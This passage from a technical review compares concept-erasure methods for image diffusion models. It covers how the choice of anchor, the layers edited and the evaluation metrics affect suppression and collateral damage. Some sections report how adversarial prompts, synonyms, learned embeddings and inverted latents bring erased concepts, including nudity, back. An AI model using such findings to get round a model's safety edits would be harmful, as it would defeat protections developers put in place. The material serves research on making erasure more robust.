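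The same measure also favours distant anchors. CLIP presumably gives a picture of a wolf a higher similarity to the word "cat" than it gives a picture of a chair. Redirecting "cat" to "chair" would then score better than redirecting it to "wolf", even if neither model could still draw a cat. Some of the extra suppression measured for distant anchors may only reflect what the model draws in place of the erased concept, in which case the 0.18 in the last column makes these anchors look better than they are.

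The Boundary Controlled Trade-off Score partly addresses this problem by giving no credit for suppression beyond a threshold. Siblings had the highest average on that score. But the result depends on the threshold, and a classifier would measure more directly whether the erased concept is still there.

### Whether distant anchors resemble the empty prompt

Bui and colleagues found that unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' table, distant anchors harmed neighbours almost twice as much as the generic group did, which includes the empty prompt.

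One possible reason is that the generic group also includes categories such as "animal", "vehicle" and "toy". If these categories did little damage, the group's average could be low even if the empty prompt did a lot. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. For the empty prompt to match the distant anchors' 4.54%, the categories would have to average only 0.58%, less than half the damage from near-synonyms.

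The editing methods probably matter more. Bui and colleagues train the model to change its noise predictions, and in their tests the empty prompt removed English springers completely. Zhang and colleagues don't name the editor in their comparison, but they used SPEED in the closely related experiment on 100 objects. With SPEED, the empty prompt is often a weak anchor. It left cats recognisable in 85% of images and dogs in 97.5%. An edit that changes the erased concept so little should also do less damage to neighbouring concepts. This may be why the empty prompt looks harmful in Bui and colleagues' study, where it erased much more, and gentle in Zhang and colleagues'.

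The measures could also contribute. CLIP similarity can fall gradually as a concept degrades, while top-five recognition changes only when the concept drops out of the classifier's top five predictions. Two anchors that degrade a neighbour by different amounts could therefore have similar scores in NetFive.

### Concepts that work with almost any anchor

The choice of anchor matters much more for some concepts than for others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with SPEED, pigs remained recognisable in 1.5% of images when the anchor was the empty prompt, 0.5% when it was "ground" and none when it was "sheep". Cats remained recognisable in 85% of images with the empty prompt, 92% with "ground" and none with "dog". The runs with sibling anchors ("sheep" and "dog") also used different retained concepts, but the runs with the empty prompt and "ground" differed only in the anchor.

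To find out why concepts differ, the team studied 100 objects, 100 celebrities and 101 artistic styles. For each concept, they copied the 16 edited cross-attention units, one at a time, from an erased model into the original and measured how much the concept faded. On average, a single unit accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, but only 26% for objects and 24% for styles.

They also erased each concept with seven kinds of anchor. Within each category, concepts whose effect was spread across more units tended to survive erasure better, with correlations of about 0.4. "Dog" was one of the more spread-out concepts and "corgi" one of the more concentrated.

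The team interprets this as greater sensitivity to the anchor, but their main measure is the average remaining response across all seven anchors. A concept that was equally hard to erase with every anchor would score as highly sensitive, even though the choice of anchor made no difference. The spread between the best and worst anchor would be a better measure. The correlations do show that some concepts are harder to erase in general.

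### A method that makes little use of the anchor

Sun and colleagues found much smaller differences between anchors, probably because of how their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), works. OCE is a closed-form edit that replaces the key matrix $W$ with $PW$, where $P$ is a rotation or reflection, instead of adding a change to $W$. This preserves the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them.

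For a single erased concept, let $g$ be its original key and $g_*$ the anchor's key, both scaled to length one. The part of $g$ that the anchor does not share is

$$r=g-(g^{T}g_*)\,g_* .$$

The erasure part of the objective minimises $r^{T}Pg$ over $P$, which turns the erased concept away from $r$. Another part keeps the retained concepts, and words from ordinary captions, close to their original positions. A standard matrix factorisation gives the best $P$ directly.

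The anchor in this objective only determines which part of the erased concept's old direction may stay. The objective does not pull the concept all the way to the anchor. If the anchor is perpendicular to the erased concept, then $g^{T}g_*=0$ and $r=g$, so the anchor drops out of the formula and all perpendicular anchors give the same edit. If the anchor has the same key as the erased concept, then $r=0$ and there is nothing to erase.

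Most anchors lie between these extremes, but the length of $r$ can still differ little between them. With the average similarities that Chatthee and colleagues measured for celebrities, $r$ would have a length of 0.88 for the generic anchor and 0.93 for a random object, a difference of about 6%.

OCE treats several erased concepts as the subspace spanned by their keys. If 100 names contribute one direction each and share a single anchor, that anchor can exempt at most one of the 100 directions, so changing it should make very little difference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, with this design, the resulting images may fall between concepts and not match the anchor precisely.

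They tested anchors on five classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of ten everyday objects and animals. The overall score, a harmonic mean of suppression and preservation, was 95.2 for the empty prompt, 96.0 for a random anchor and 97.0 for the anchor they chose. A classifier still recognised the erased class in 7.4%, 6.2% and 4.6% of images, respectively. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was 97.9%, 98.3% and 98.7%, the last of which matches the original model.

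The anchors were "truck" for automobile, "cat" for bird, "dog" for cat, "horse" for deer and "sky" for airplane. The paper describes each anchor as in the same broad category as the erased concept, although "sky" clearly is not. The other four are also classes in the test. If the classifier had to pick one of the ten classes after cat is erased, it would label a clear picture of a dog "dog", but it might label an image of nothing in particular "cat". The scoring could therefore favour anchors that are also test classes.

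In a larger test, the team erased 100 celebrities at once and checked 100 others:

| Anchor | Overall score | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Celebrity" (the team's choice) | 95.48 | 3.44% | 94.42% | 18.33 | 26.33 |
| "Person" | 95.32 | 3.85% | 94.50% | 18.29 | 26.40 |
| "Car" | 95.10 | 4.48% | 94.68% | 18.18 | 25.85 |
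| "Cat" | 93.95 | 4.24% | 92.20% | 18.45 | 25.92 |
| Empty prompt | 93.60 | 4.28% | 91.58% | 18.64 | 26.04 |

Redirecting to "car" preserved other celebrities slightly better than redirecting to "person" or "celebrity", so closeness in meaning does not explain the order. With 500 images in each group, the best and worst anchors differ by about five images in suppression and about 15 in preservation. The test also has no sibling anchors, since "person" and "celebrity" are both broader categories.

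Changing the weight on the erasure term had a larger effect than changing the anchor. With "celebrity" as the anchor, raising the weight from 900 to 1,200 lowered recognition of the erased celebrities from 3.44% to 2.03%, but also lowered recognition of the remaining celebrities from 94.42% to 89.73%.

Sun and colleagues also tested a version of OCE that matches each erased concept directly to its anchor. It was less effective when erasing 100 celebrities, and they did not repeat the anchor comparison with it. Larger differences between anchors in that version would support the explanation that the subspace objective makes the choice of anchor matter less.

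### Comparing anchors at equal suppression

None of the four studies adjusts the strength of each edit so that all the anchors suppress the erased concept equally. An anchor may therefore preserve other concepts well only because its edit erased less.

Sun and colleagues' tests of different weights allow a rough version of this comparison. With "celebrity" as the anchor and a weight of 600, recognition was 7.70% for the erased celebrities and 93.48% for the others. Linear interpolation between this result and the one for a weight of 900 gives an estimate of what "celebrity" would preserve at the suppression level of each other anchor. The empty prompt left 4.28% of the erased celebrities recognisable and preserved 91.6% of the others. At the same suppression level, "celebrity" would preserve about 94.2%.

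By the same estimate, "cat" was about two points worse than "celebrity" at equal suppression, while "person" and "car" were up to half a point better. After this adjustment, the empty prompt still looks like a poor choice, but an unrelated word can do as well as a broader category. This may apply only to OCE, which depends so little on the anchor.

A full test would adjust the strength of the edit for each kind of anchor, including siblings and broader categories, until a classifier found the erased concept in, say, 5% of images, and then compare the damage to neighbours. It would keep the retained concepts the same and exclude the anchors from the neighbours used for scoring. Any method whose results vary as much as those of Zhao and colleagues would also need several training runs.

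The main results in all four studies come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Bui and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated NetFive on a Stable Diffusion 2 model, which has a similar architecture. Sun and colleagues applied OCE to FLUX, a transformer-based generator, but did not compare anchors on it, so these experiments don't show whether close anchors have the same advantage in that kind of model.

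## How completely a redirected concept is removed

Most of the suppression figures so far come from prompts that use the erased concept's name. A low figure shows that the name no longer produces the concept, but the model might still draw it when given a synonym, a subcategory, a suggestive scene or an input without words. If it does, the edit has only redirected the name. Researchers have tested all of these cases, but they have rarely varied the anchor in those tests.

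### Which layers carry the redirection

When Zhang and colleagues, the SELECT team, copied the 16 edited cross-attention units one by one into the original model, a technique called causal tracing, they also measured how widely the effect of an edit spreads. They used only edited models in which CLIP recognised the erased concept in under 3% of images. If $R$ is the original model's response to the erased concept and $R_u$ is the response after copying unit $u$, that unit's share of the effect is $p_u$, and the dispersion is $D$:

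$$p_u=\frac{\max(R-R_u,0)}{\sum_v\max(R-R_v,0)},\qquad D=\frac{1}{16}\exp\Big(-\sum_u p_u\log p_u\Big).$$

$D$ is 1 if all the units contribute equally and about 0.06 if only one unit contributes. Multiplying $D$ by 16 gives the number of equally important units that would produce the same spread.

In the tests with seven kinds of anchor, the team counted an anchor as a failure if it lowered the response by less than 0.035.

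| Category | Dispersion | Equivalent number of units | Effect due to the top five units | Anchors that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.229 | 3.7 | 89.3% | 3.3% |
| Objects | 0.633 | 10.1 | 70.2% | 10.9% |
| Artistic styles | 0.658 | 10.5 | 68.6% | 34.7% |

Redirecting a celebrity's name seems to depend on three or four units and works with almost any anchor, but redirecting an artist's style depends on many more units and fails with about a third of anchors.

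However, the failure rates for celebrities and styles may not be comparable. The team's averages imply that the response started at about 0.94 for celebrities and 0.30 for styles and objects. The first figure looks like the accuracy of a face recogniser and the second like a CLIP similarity. If so, an anchor passed by removing 4% of the response to a celebrity, but had to remove about 12% of the response to a style. The different measures could also affect dispersion. The formula counts only falls in the response, so small random changes in CLIP similarity would make an effect look more spread out.

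Styles and objects have similar starting values, so comparing them is safer. Anchors failed three times as often for styles even though the dispersion of the two is almost the same, so dispersion can't be the main reason for the difference.

Dispersion and failure rate are also weakly correlated within each category. The correlations are 0.42 for styles, 0.37 for celebrities and 0.32 for objects, so dispersion accounts for only 10% to 17% of the variation in failure rate. Rank correlations are lower, at 0.27 to 0.39.

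Among celebrities, dispersion has a much stronger correlation, −0.69, with the size of the drop in response. But the edits removed about 93% of the response on average, so the size of the drop depends mostly on how well the original model drew each person. The correlation may mainly show that effects look more dispersed for celebrities whom the model drew poorly before the edits.

Like the average remaining response, the failure rate can't separate concepts that resist every anchor from concepts for which the choice of anchor matters.

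Causal tracing shows where the redirection takes place, not whether the concept is gone. SPEED changes only the keys and values in cross-attention and leaves the rest of the network, which turns those signals into a picture, unchanged.

### Synonyms and indirect descriptions

Tests with synonyms provide the best evidence that the anchor affects completeness. Across nine object concepts, Zhang and colleagues found that the original model produced the concept in 94.6% of images prompted with synonyms. After erasure with SPEED, it did so in 49.5% with the empty prompt as the anchor, 44.1% with "ground" and 7.6% with SELECT's sibling anchors. The SELECT runs also differed in which concepts they retained, but those were close neighbours of the erased concept, and protecting them should make synonyms harder to suppress. The anchor is therefore the likelier cause of the improvement.

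These synonyms are an easy test, though, because most of them contain the erased name. Those for "corgi" are "Welsh corgi", "Pembroke corgi" and "corgi dog", and those for "banana" include "ripe banana". Of the nine concepts, only "garbage truck" and "motorcycle" have no synonym containing the full name. Their synonyms include "refuse truck" and "motorbike". These two concepts also survived most often, in 22% of images for garbage trucks and, judging from the overall average, about 35% for motorcycles. "Pig" is a partial counterexample, because "swine" and "hog" stopped working completely. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the improvement comes from changing the name itself more thoroughly.

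Bui and colleagues ran a harder test after erasing five objects at a time. They used synonyms such as "fuel dispenser" for "gas pump" and "skydiving chute" for "parachute", and counted an object as recognised if it was among a classifier's top five guesses:

| Method | Erased objects, own names | Erased objects, synonyms | Other objects, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.6% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
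| UCE | 0.0% | 0.8% | 43.8% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 15.3% | 73.3% |
| ESD | 11.1% | 18.4% | 62.8% |
| Kumari and colleagues | 3.2% | 32.6% | 80.3% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 37.7% | 90.0% |

AGE appears to erase an object almost completely when the prompt uses the object's own name, but synonyms bring the object back in more than a third of images. The methods that best preserve other objects also tend to block the fewest synonyms. This makes sense because a synonym, like a neighbouring concept, lies close to the erased concept, so an edit that changes little around the erased name will often leave both intact.

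Some results that count against AGE may be correct, because the synonyms for "English springer" include "Welsh springer spaniel" and "English cocker spaniel", which are different breeds. When the original model drew a Welsh springer spaniel, the classifier ranked English springer first in only 2.5% of images but in the top five in 72.5%. A method that correctly preserved the Welsh breed would therefore score worse. The table also compares whole methods, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from their anchors.

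Xue and colleagues tested their method, CRCE, on indirect descriptions as well as synonyms. Their dataset covers 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. For each one, a language model wrote 15 other ways to refer to it, such as "The first mouse character by Walt Disney" for Mickey Mouse. The team used ten of these for training and the other five for testing.

After training, expressions on the training list still produced the erased object in 12.8% of images, compared with 26.3% for the held-back ones. With ESD, which was trained on neither set, the figures were 37.7% and 39.9%, so the two sets were about equally hard. Training on some expressions therefore helped with others, but it helped much more with the trained ones, so the method was still partly erasing a list of names.

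The gap did not appear for celebrities or characters. Given these indirect descriptions, the original model produced the right celebrity in only 18% of images and the right character in 30%. An erased concept can re-emerge through a description only if the model can generate the concept from that description, so newer generators with better text encoders might be more vulnerable. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and don't test this.

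A low figure for synonyms can also indicate general damage to the model. UCE reduced the figure for held-back object expressions to 8.4%, but accuracy on related objects that it should have preserved fell from 80.6% to 14.6%. MACE reached 9.1% while keeping accuracy on related objects at 68.8%.

### Subcategories and added details

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* sets a broader standard for complete removal. Erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars, and erasing "car" should also remove "a small red metallic car". Its benchmark has 5,056 prompts, which combine 79 everyday objects from 11 categories with three sizes, three colours and three materials. The researchers generated four images per prompt with each of six erasure methods at their default settings.

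After an object or one of its variants was erased, prompts for it and its more detailed versions still produced it in 23% to 34% of images, as measured with CLIP, compared with 93% for the original model. With all six methods, the concept appeared more often as prompts became less similar to the erased one. In one example, several methods stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". The text encoder mixes "bird" with the surrounding words, so its embedding in the second prompt differs slightly from the one that was edited.

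Erasing a whole category worked much worse. After the researchers erased "vehicle", 92% to 95% of the images generated from prompts for particular vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before the edit. For seven of the 11 categories, the share was at least 81% with every method. The largest drop was for kitchen items, from 95% to between 59% and 66%.

Whether this counts as failure depends on what the developer wanted. An edit that leaves closely related concepts intact scores well on most preservation tests, and a test of "vehicle" alone would not show that the model could still draw cars. The only remedy tested was to list the variants for erasure as well. Erasing them one after another suppressed the object better than erasing them all at once, but even then, models edited with some methods still drew something resembling a couch after every listed variant of "couch" had been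 erased.

An erased object's attributes can also remain in the image. With prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", the original model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%. The couch appeared less often, but its colour tended to move to the plant.

### Words that suggest the concept

A prompt describing an ordinary scene can bring back an erased concept without naming it. Zhang and colleagues found that, after they erased "blood", prompts containing associated words such as "wound", "red" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains. To study this across more concepts, they used BERT to calculate the ratio between the probability of a concept's name in sentences containing its associations and its probability in neutral sentences. They also generated images and used CLIP to count how often each erased concept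 returned. Concepts with a higher ratio generally returned more often.

A model that still draws blood for the prompt "wound" after "blood" has been erased may be drawing "wound" correctly, since a picture of a wound would normally include blood. A developer trying to prevent gory images would still regard this as a failure, but it happens because nobody erased "wound". If the edit is treated as linear, changing "blood" moves "wound" only as far as their embeddings overlap.

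The anchor could still matter. A distant anchor produces a longer shift, which also moves "wound" further, and an anchor from the same kind of scene might reinforce the association. SELECT chooses its anchor based on the second idea, for which the evidence is mainly sample images.

Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence on nudity. They used a benchmark of risky prompts, many of which never mention nudity directly. A detector found 647 exposed body parts in the original model's images. With SPEED as the editor, 265 remained when the anchor was the empty prompt, 75 with "a person wearing clothes" and 15 with SELECT's anchors, which describe a gardener in overalls and a gardener planting flowers. With MACE, SELECT's anchors reduced the count from 80 to 33.

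The more specific anchors also made everyday images worse. FID rose from 25.77 with "a person wearing clothes" to 31.55 with the more specific anchors in SPEED, and from 9.20 to 14.28 in MACE. Some of the extra suppression may therefore come from a stronger change to the model as a whole.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025; not the MACE team) distinguishes two ways an erasure could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit changes how the prompt steers generation, so the model draws something else when given the erased name but can still draw the concept. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

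ESD's training changes the model's prediction for prompts that name the concept, but it does not require the concept to appear less often in images generated from prompts that omit the name.

The team tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. UCE redirected each concept to the empty prompt, and ESD had no specified replacement. RECE repeatedly searches for embeddings that still produce the concept and edits them too. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

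The other two methods don't redirect the concept to anything. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

The researchers then tried several ways of eliciting the concept. They searched automatically for an input that would produce it, gave the edited model a picture that the original model had begun, and added randomness during generation. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept:

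| Method | Own name | Searched input | Picture already begun | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, wider retraining | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
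| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt uses the concept's own name. On the harder tests, UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD let the concept return far more often than the other three. But those three also did much more harm to the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts, so part of their resistance may be general damage. The figures for added randomness are somewhat inflated, because the team kept the best of 24 attempts for each prompt.

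Resistance to one test doesn't guarantee resistance to another. For a model edited with STEREO, recognition of the erased concept rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the model received a picture that the original model had developed for ten steps instead of five. A model edited with the task-vector method resisted inputs found by search but could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues therefore treat their two categories as tendencies, with some methods in between.

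Whether a method has a destination doesn't seem to fully determine whether it removes a concept or only hides it. STEREO doesn't fit neatly into that division, and the two versions of ESD suggest that the choice of layers to edit can also greatly affect how completely a concept is removed. Both versions use the same training signal, so they send the concept to the same place. Yet retraining more of the image network roughly halved the success of searched inputs, from 65.9% to 31.8%, with almost no extra loss on unrelated concepts.

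### Inputs other than text

Weng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with M-ErasureBench, which tests three erasure methods on ten everyday objects and animals. One of the methods, Receler, trains against adversarial prompts. Besides text, the benchmark uses embeddings learned from example pictures, which stand in for a word, and inverted latents, which are noisy starting points computed from an existing picture.

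These are the shares of images in which an object detector found the erased concept. For the inverted latents, the prompt was empty:

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
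| Latent inverted with the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure mainly breaks the link between text and image. The last row fits that view, because an edit that redirects a concept's name can do little when the prompt is empty. Receler's adversarial training protected it against hostile prompts but gave it no advantage in this test.

However, the highest figures don't prove that the model retains the concept. People use learned embeddings to make a model generate objects absent from its training data, such as their own belongings, so an embedding learned on the edited model may partly reintroduce the concept. An inverted latent already contains information about the picture it came from. A model trained without any images of airplanes would be a useful control, since it might also be able to reconstruct a photograph of one.

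The embeddings learned on the original model are better evidence. They represent the concept as the unedited model encoded it, so if they still produce it after the edit, part of the original route to the concept must have survived. They produced the concept in 41.2% of images with ESD and 35.7% with UCE, far below 90% but well above the figures for ordinary prompts.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) also considers how likely the starting noise is. If a model has lost a concept, no likely starting noise should lead to a good picture of that concept. The paper found such noise for many erasure methods and several kinds of concept. This is stronger evidence that the concept remains than reconstruction alone, because unlikely noise could make a model produce almost any picture.

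Neither these tests on non-text inputs nor those by Lu and colleagues varied the anchor. They show that a model can still produce a concept after its name stops working, but not whether redirecting Grumpy Cat to "cat" would hide it more or less thoroughly than redirecting it to the empty prompt. TEA's experiment on nudity did vary the anchors and use adversarial prompts. Those prompts succeeded slightly more often when the anchors didn't mention clothing, but TEA's training blocked most of them with either set of anchors.

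## What people see when they ask for an erased concept

When an erasure works, the person who typed the prompt still gets a picture. It may be a convincing substitute, something generic or a visibly broken image. Developers disagree about which is best, and the most common measures of erasure can't distinguish between the three outcomes.

### One prompt, several anchors

With "painting" as the anchor, Kumari and colleagues aim for the prompt "a painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" to produce an ordinary painting of the same trees.

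A sibling anchor replaces Van Gogh's style with another recognisable one, and the new style can change the composition as well as the brushwork. Photorealism, one of SELECT's examples, would probably keep the olive grove, but the straight lines of De Stijl might leave no recognisable trees.

When an erased concept is redirected to the empty prompt, the image depends on what else the user typed. If Van Gogh is erased, a prompt that also mentions olive trees still gives the model something to draw, but "Van Gogh" alone does not. Different concepts can then look alike, as when garbage trucks and cassette players both turned into a background-like picture.

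Optimised anchors produce the images that are hardest to predict. Zhao and colleagues designed AdvAnchor's perturbations to "degrade the generation quality of undesirable concepts", but this aim doesn't specify what should appear instead.

For objects, a sibling concept usually fits the scene. The October 2026 version of SELECT, by Zhang and colleagues, redirects "watermelon" to "pumpkin", "motorcycle" to "scooter" and "Spider-Man" to "Batman". A prompt for Spider-Man on a rooftop should therefore still produce a costumed hero on a rooftop, but the hero will be a character owned by another company.

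The editing method also affects whether the anchor appears. Zhang and colleagues redirected "church" to "factory" on FLUX. Their double-projection method produced industrial buildings, while UCE's images kept the architectural features of churches. The SELECT paper reports a different failure with MACE, where a fixed anchor badly damaged the structure of the images, while a sibling produced a recognisable dog of another breed. Both papers rely on sample images here, so it is unclear how often these results occur.

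### Whether the rest of the prompt survives

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. The paper tests five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, using the empty prompt wherever a method needs an anchor.

One of their measures, Gecko, uses a language model to turn a prompt into questions and a vision-language model to answer them from the image. Gecko generated six questions for a prompt about a tiger on a rocky outcrop, surrounded by mountains and a calm blue sky. The original model's image scored 100. After MACE erased "cat", the model's image still showed the mountains and blue sky but no tiger, and scored 50.

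The same team also scored prompts that named an erased concept, using goat, goldfish, cat and Van Gogh:

| Model | Prompts naming the erased concept | Prompts for other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1 | 77.6 |
| UCE | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 43.1 | 68.6 |
| MACE | 38.2 | 67.9 |

The scores in the middle column had to fall because some questions ask about the erased concept. UCE's score may have fallen the least because UCE removed less of the concept than the other methods did. Across the benchmark's ten object concepts, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's images, compared with 15.6% for MACE and 8.7% for AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts. MACE scored lower than AdvUnlearn even though CLIP recognised the erased object in more of its images, so MACE may have lost more of the surrounding scene.

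A good substitute also doesn't raise the Gecko score. Three of the six questions about the tiger mention the animal, so a well-drawn wolf on the same outcrop would also score 50.

A fairer test would compare the image only with the harmless part of the prompt. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with a CLIP score for "in-prompt retainability". *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) uses ChatGPT to rewrite 200 nudity prompts without the erased concept, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", and checks whether edited models can still draw the neutral versions. Researchers could adapt this by giving the models the original prompts and scoring the images against the neutral rewrites, which would measure how much of their request users still get when they trigger the erasure.

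### Nudity and the gardener

A substitute can be very specific. SELECT redirects "nudity" to "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "sexual" to "a gardener planting flowers in a public park". Zhang and colleagues argue that "people in clothes" doesn't counteract nudity strongly enough, while an unrelated anchor loses the person and produces confusing images, so they try to keep the person and scene but change the clothing and behaviour.

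The table breaks down NudeNet's counts for the team's risky prompts. It lists female breasts, buttocks and genitals separately because the total also includes armpits, bellies, feet and male chests.

| Editor and anchor | All detections | Breasts (female), buttocks and genitals | CLIP score, everyday captions | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 647 | 312 | 31.30 | – |
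| SPEED, empty prompt | 265 | 136 | 26.99 | 40.85 |
| SPEED, clothed person | 75 | 42 | 30.30 | 25.77 |
| SPEED, gardener | 15 | 8 | 28.26 | 31.55 |
| MACE, clothed person | 80 | 30 | 29.65 | 9.20 |
| MACE, gardener | 33 | 9 | 29.06 | 14.28 |

The gardener anchors suppressed nudity much better than the clothed person did, even on the narrower count. But the totals overstate the gain, because 26 of the 60 detections that disappeared under SPEED, and 26 of the 47 under MACE, were of armpits, bellies, feet or male chests. Someone in a sleeveless top could add to the total, while long sleeves and overalls cover nearly everything the detector detects.

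Redirecting to a clothed person changes whether someone is dressed, but anchors such as the gardener also add an occupation, an outfit, flowers and a park that nobody requested. A user who asks for a figure study in a studio might accept a clothed person but not want a gardener. The model may also associate gardeners with a particular age, sex or skin colour, and change the person in the picture to match.

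Zhang and colleagues list other candidates, including a beekeeper in a protective suit, a welder in a helmet and a dentist examining a patient's teeth. Redirecting to the beekeeper or the welder might also hide the person's face. Counting exposed body parts can't show whether the person, pose or room remained.

Redirecting to the gardener also made everyday images worse than redirecting to the clothed person did, on both FID and CLIP score. Overalls and flower beds may be appearing in ordinary pictures of people, or image quality may have dropped in general. FID can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could check by counting overalls and plants in images whose captions mention people but not gardening.

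These results don't favour the empty prompt, however. Under SPEED, it left the most nudity and had the worst scores on everyday captions.

### Why a broken image can score well

FID on everyday captions is little help in judging what replaces an erased concept, because most of those captions don't mention the concept. Some researchers also compute FID on the erased concept, comparing the edited model's images with the original model's. Zhao and colleagues count a larger distance as better erasure, and Kumari and colleagues do the same with KID.

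FID summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The following example uses invented numbers:

| Images for the prompt "Van Gogh" | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from original Van Gogh images | Distance from ordinary paintings |
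|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Edited model that draws ordinary paintings | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Edited model that draws grey static | 8 | 0 | 65 | 26 |

If a larger distance from the original images is better, a model that produces static will score much better than one that draws ordinary paintings. Measuring the distance from the anchor's images would favour the model that draws ordinary paintings. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a similar use of LPIPS to compare generated images with anchor images. But this needs an anchor whose images the developer would accept.

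Zhao and colleagues' results show that a large FID doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. For Van Gogh, AdvAnchor's whole-prediction version had a higher FID than ESD (404.5 compared with 278.4), but a classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 34.0% of AdvAnchor's images and only 4.8% of ESD's. SDD failed to erase Kilian Eng's style, which the classifier recognised in 96.4% of images, but its FID was still 196.7.

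A low CLIP score is just as ambiguous, because a good substitute and an incoherent image can both match the erased name poorly. Zhang and colleagues say researchers still need to check the images for distortion when the score is low. Li and colleagues warn that stronger erasure can make the model lose other knowledge. To check whether their own erasure was strong enough, they recruited 30 people to vote on whether Snoopy, Mickey Mouse or SpongeBob had visibly disappeared from images.

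That vote tests suppression more directly than a CLIP score does, but it records only whether the character is present, so a charming cartoon dog and a grey smear count as equally successful. ESD's user study has the same limitation.

CLIP accuracy is a partial improvement because it also compares the image with the anchor. But it can only label an image as the erased concept or the anchor, even when the image is static.

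### Measuring the substitute

*Erasing with Precision* proposes a measure that tries to reward a good substitute. A vision-language model captions the original and edited models' images for the same prompt, and a text encoder turns the captions into vectors $t$ and $t'$. The score is

$$M_1=s\,\cos(t,t'),$$

where $s$ is 0 if both the captioning model and a separate detector still find the erased concept, and 1 otherwise. If Elon Musk becomes another man in the same pose and setting, the captions should remain similar and the score should be high.

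The paper tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. For styles, copyrighted content and celebrities, every method scored between 0.928 and 0.977. Scores for objects ranged from 0.485 for ESD to 0.957 for Receler, and many of the failures were on cats, dogs and frogs.

The results for SDD, which redirects concepts to the empty prompt, suggest that $M_1$ may not detect broken images. SDD's $M_1$ was about 0.94 in every category, even though in these tests its CLIP score on everyday captions fell to between 34% and 40% of the original model's and its image fidelity score was zero. Something may have gone wrong in this set-up, because SDD preserved other styles well in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But if a model this badly damaged can score 0.94, $M_1$ probably measures mostly whether the concept is gone, with caption similarity adding little.

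The same paper found that CLIP score and a measure similar to FID, both computed on everyday captions, differed little across the other ten methods. *EMMA* (2025), another benchmark, includes image quality but defines it as how well an image matches its text, so for a prompt that names an erased concept, a perfect match would mean the erasure had failed.

EraseBench measures visual quality directly, but for neighbours of the erased concept. A model trained on human feedback scores the images for freedom from visible defects and for attractiveness. After "cat" was erased, the score of similar animals for freedom from defects fell from 87.7 to between 72.4 and 74.6, depending on the method, and their attractiveness score fell from 80.9 to between 71.8 and 73.8. The images had misaligned body parts and awkward cropping, and they lacked sharpness.

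People noticed the difference too. In *EraseBench*, the first version of the paper, 11 participants each compared 50 pairs of images from the original model and a model edited with UCE:

| Question | Original preferred | Neutral | Edited preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall quality | 74.2% | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| Fewer distortions | 68.2% | 20.2% | 11.6% |
| Better match to the text | 55.6% | 40.9% | 3.5% |

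The participants came from the researchers' own institution and saw only images of concepts that erasure should have left intact. Their ratings show that erasure can make neighbouring concepts look worse, but not what the model produces when prompted for the erased concept.

Amara and colleagues also tried named anchors, redirecting Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat to "Internet meme". Sample images of neighbouring concepts still had defects. Adding similar concepts to the retained set improved those images, but the erased concept gradually returned, so a user who asked for Grumpy Cat could also see a partly erased version of it.

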